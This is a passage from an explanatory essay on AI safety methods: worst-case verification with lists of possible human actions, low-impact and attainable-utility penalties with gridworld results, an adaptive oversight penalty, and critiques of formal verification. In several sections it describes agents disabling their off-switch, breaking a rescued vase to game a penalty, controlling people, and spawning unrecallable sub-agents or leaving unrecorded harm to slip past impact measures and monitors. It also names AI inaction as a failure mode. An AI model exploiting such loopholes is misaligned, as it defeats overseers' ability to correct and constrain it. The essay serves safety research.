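Dalrymple and colleagues would model people in a similar way, by listing what a person might do without assigning a probability to each action. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. For the clerk, the possible actions might be correcting an address, adding a customer or leaving the records alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest these lists of possible actions because they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and understandable. Such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. People can read and criticise a list much more easily. A system can also combine a strict model of its sensors with a loose model of the people around it.

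The method becomes less useful as the lists grow. If the clerk might also run any command that arrives by email, the verifier has to reject every plan that leaves the clerk with full access to the database. If any record might change at any moment, no plan, including doing nothing, can guarantee that the nine o'clock correction will last. The specification could count only harm the AI adds, but then doing nothing may be the only plan that passes.

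In an online comment as davidad, Dalrymple called an AI system that does nothing "the most likely failure mode" of his approach. He thinks some valuable tasks can avoid this failure, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures. The robots would talk to people only through a highly structured script, which would keep the list of relevant human behaviour short. He concedes that such tasks may not be enough to end the period of greatest risk from AI.

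Dalrymple also discusses this outcome in a reply under *A list of core AI safety problems*. If the verifier's bounds are too loose to justify confidence in a plan, the plan never leaves the isolated computer that produced it. He calls this "a flop rather than a foom". "Foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly grows out of control.

Rejecting a plan does no harm if people accept the rejection, but a company whose migration is due by morning has a strong reason to shorten the lists until a plan passes. Each time it removes an item, it assumes that people or machines won't do what the item describes. If they do, the proof no longer protects the company.

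### An AI that changes as little as possible

The other approach compares the world with how it would be if the AI had not acted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the goal

U = u − μI

where u is its score for the task, I is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The score u has an upper limit, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous score.

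Their baseline is the world in which nobody switched the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they send the starting signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. The AI compares the world where the signal gets through, X, with the world where it doesn't, ¬X.

No two worlds are identical down to the last atom, so Armstrong and Levinstein describe each world by a long list of variables, V. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any combination v of values:

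I = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|

For example, if switching on the AI raises the probability of some combination from 2 to 5 per cent, the penalty is at least 0.03.

The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. The variables also don't have to describe what people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with millions or billions of them, an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some. The variables therefore stand in for harmful latent state that nobody has thought of.

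This measure works better for large effects than for small ones. The copying program changes a customer's address back without affecting Dhaka or Shanghai, so it would add almost nothing to the penalty. A very powerful AI might also defeat the measure by taking control of the variables and setting them to their expected values. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this, and intend the penalty to stop an AI before it can do so.

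Choosing μ is also hard. People could start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. But the AI might still do nothing after a million small reductions and then become dangerous at the next one. There may be no safe value, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect AI development and economic policy for years.

One way around this is to split a task between two AIs that each assume the other is off. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine using a laser to deflect an asteroid, with one AI calculating the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each expects the laser to miss because it assumes the other won't supply its number, so it can give the correct answer and still expect to have little impact. This fails if the AIs can observe that both are on.

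Dalrymple's list includes a similar penalty, for making the world diverge from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. By itself, it would reward an AI for controlling people. If the model gave the clerk an 80 per cent chance of taking lunch at noon, the AI could reduce the expected divergence by making sure the clerk did so. Dalrymple would leave out the odds, as in the lists of possible behaviour, and he argues that the best way to limit the largest possible divergence is then to leave people alone. A commenter asked how he would define divergence, and how the AI could do anything useful when all its actions have knock-on effects. The post doesn't settle either question.

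### Keeping options open

Later proposals measure what an AI could still achieve after an action, instead of listing facts about the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts with how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If the quickest route from x to z takes n steps, the reachability ρ(x; z) is γⁿ, where γ is a number such as 0.99. A state ten steps away then has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

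Let s be the current state, s′ the baseline state and N the number of possible states. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(ρ(s′; z) − ρ(s; z), 0), summed over all states z

The penalty grows with the damage. A simpler rule based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

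Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to attainable utility preservation, which uses a set of auxiliary goals in place of states. Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward for an action is

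r(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after some action. The absolute changes add up to 4, and the baseline scores add up to 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty for the action is 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13.

Increases count as well as decreases, because an agent that gains the ability to avoid being switched off becomes harder to correct. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people really want. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They think this works because many goals depend on the same things, so preserving the ability to pursue some tends to preserve the ability to pursue others.

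They tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time or stays still. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt to break, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. These were the results for several versions:

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
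|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, original form | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Without looking several steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Counting only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
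| Compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

When λ was above 1, the version that didn't look ahead never reached its goal in any test, so inaction is a risk with these penalties too.

### Baselines and delayed effects

The choice of baseline explains several of the failures. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it.

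Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but causes a different problem. In that world the vase breaks, so an agent that rescues it is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can therefore collect the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty.

Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it later. But comparing only the next moment can miss effects that take time to appear, a weakness end-state checks share.

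The off-switch test shows how large the error can be. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, with each later point worth 0.996 times the one before. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch on the first step, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250 points. If it waits, it can still disable the switch on the second step, so waiting appears to lose only 1 point. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1 instead of 250.

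The full version corrects this by simulating what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several more steps. It compares the result with doing nothing throughout, so the agent ends up switched on in one case and off in the other. Turner and colleagues ran these rollouts to the ninth step, so an effect that first appeared at the tenth could still be missed.

Krakovna and colleagues' version has no last step, but it gives later steps less weight. With one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a comparison made at six o'clock would give about 16 per cent of the weight to everything from nine onward and less than a millionth to everything more than a day away. The nightly job that deletes the invoices after four months would therefore hardly count. A factor of 0.99999 would put about 18 per cent of the weight beyond four months, but the model would then have to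 predict those months accurately.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats does not count as harm.

### What the penalties can and can't measure

Each penalty needs a model in which the latent state makes a difference. If the model's states include only the tables, the same state describes the world with and without the copying program, so relative reachability is identical in both. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and calculated reachability between all pairs of states. They say the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

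Auxiliary goals can stand in for missing variables. An agent trained to keep customers' addresses up to date might learn that some actions make this harder, even if nobody has told it about copying programs. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few task-related goals could make an agent cautious when it can't see the whole state, but their gridworld experiments don't test this.

These measures also have a weakness for time-limited plans. They measure what the agent could still achieve if it tried, and an AI that started the copying program can usually stop it. If stopping the program adds one step to a ten-step route, the reachability of the clerk's preferred state falls only from about 0.904 to 0.895. But the AI shuts down at six and can't take that step afterward. To measure the effect of a leftover, the company would have to estimate what people could still achieve without the AI.

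### How a sub-agent keeps the measured effect low

Attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in the AI's own abilities, so an AI can give power to a sub-agent without a penalty. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to control as many rented servers as possible, and the AI could control 10 if it did nothing. It then creates a sub-agent that can control 50 more. If the sub-agent obeys the AI, the AI's score on this goal rises by 50 to 60, but if it ignores the AI and leaves it with its original 10, there is no change to penalize.

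The penalty is therefore smaller for creating a sub-agent that nobody can recall. Counting only decreases doesn't help, because the AI can then create an obedient sub-agent without penalty. The step-by-step baseline makes the loophole worse. Once the sub-agent exists, the baseline in which the AI does nothing includes it, so the sub-agent's later behaviour adds nothing to the penalty for the AI's later actions.

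The gridworld experiments couldn't reveal this loophole because their agents could only move or stay still. The loophole is less of a problem for Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, which compares whole worlds regardless of who changes them. That penalty would apply to a sub-agent that took over the stock market, but not to one that did nothing until after the date of the last variable or one that kept every variable at its expected value.

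Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the related problem of an AI that modifies itself. They aren't fully reassured by the argument that a low-impact AI would make sure its future versions were low-impact too. They also point out that many AIs could have a large combined impact even if each one has little. Making the AIs indifferent to one another might fix this, but Armstrong and Levinstein call it a patch and say it doesn't rule out further problems.

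### A penalty that adjusts itself

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation for present AI agents. The original method needs the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal. It also has no principled way to choose λ and doesn't limit how often the agent does something bad. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other system that gives each action a numerical score. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing.

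Their method adjusts λ after each step:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm recorded at that step (from 0 to 1), α is the highest acceptable average harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, a full violation raises λ by 0.95 and a clean step lowers it by 0.05. One full violation therefore offsets 19 clean steps, which keeps violations to about one step in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average stays at or below α even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as enough caution makes the agent safe. In their tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger coding agent that was trying to do harm. The method also substantially reduced ethical violations in text-based games with little loss of reward. In both settings, the violation rates closely matched the targets.

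This is an advance for harm that someone records promptly. But if the AI leaves a copying program running, nobody records any harm at six, and the method lowers λ as if the step had been harmless. The proof limits the average of the recorded values, so it doesn't cover harm that nobody traces back to the AI. The overseers might object to the program before it starts, but only if their scores reflect the danger.

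### Can a world model be complete enough?

Worst-case proofs and impact penalties both need a model that includes everything that matters, and critics doubt that anyone can build one for the open world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, lists the most substantive critiques as a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds and an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification.

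The critics first argue that a proof is about symbols, and applies to a machine only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to rule out errors in the design of its landing computer. This didn't prove that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Makers of self-driving cars also verify some components, but they can't guarantee that a car won't crash.

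The critics also argue that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier might need to predict its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

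Defenders reply that the framework doesn't demand certainty. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's claim that the framework's advocates want failure rates of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainty that people can estimate, but it is less helpful when the model leaves something out entirely, because whoever sets the allowance for missing causes has to guess how large it should be.

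Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can seriously threaten people only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But an AI can succeed by predicting only what affects its goal. The AI in the database example can make the tables match at six without knowing that another team will name a folder "staging" four months later, but a safety proof has to cover the folder too. Even if the AI knows about such things, people may not be able to extract that knowledge in a form they can check.

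Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that the model will support a useful guarantee, or that building it is a better use of money than monitoring the AI or limiting what it can do.

The disagreement is sharpest over whether a guarantee can cover people's minds. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Dalrymple's suggestions mostly avoid the question by limiting contact between AI systems and people. In one, AI supervisors of roughly human ability would reject any action by a more capable system that they could read as a meaningful message to a person. This restriction could work for a robot that installs solar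 panels, but it would rule out a general-purpose chatbot.

Another commenter calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". The commenter also says that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only relative to the model, and monitoring is how people find out that the model is wrong.

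Which side is right depends on the specification as well as the setting. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two goals for machines that make DNA. The first is to build a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If people supply a list of forbidden sequences, the proof mainly concerns how the machine compares each order with the list, which engineers can model well. The second is to build a machine that accepts a new sequence only if the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, which requires knowledge of biology that the critics say nobody has. The machine with the list is much more practical, but it can make an unlisted dangerous sequence.

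The same distinction applies to software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, though he doesn't think it replaces other safety work. If the migration AI can run only its short list of approved commands and nothing else can reach the two servers, engineers may be able to model every relevant state. If the AI can also send emails and hire outside services, the critics are right that no one can list everything it might cause.

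Negotiations such as those over the medical pumps are even harder. A cautious model has to include the possibility that the rival will sell untested pumps whatever the AI does. If the specification forbids that outcome, no plan for the negotiations can pass. If it forbids only making the outcome more likely, the company needs to know what the rival believes.
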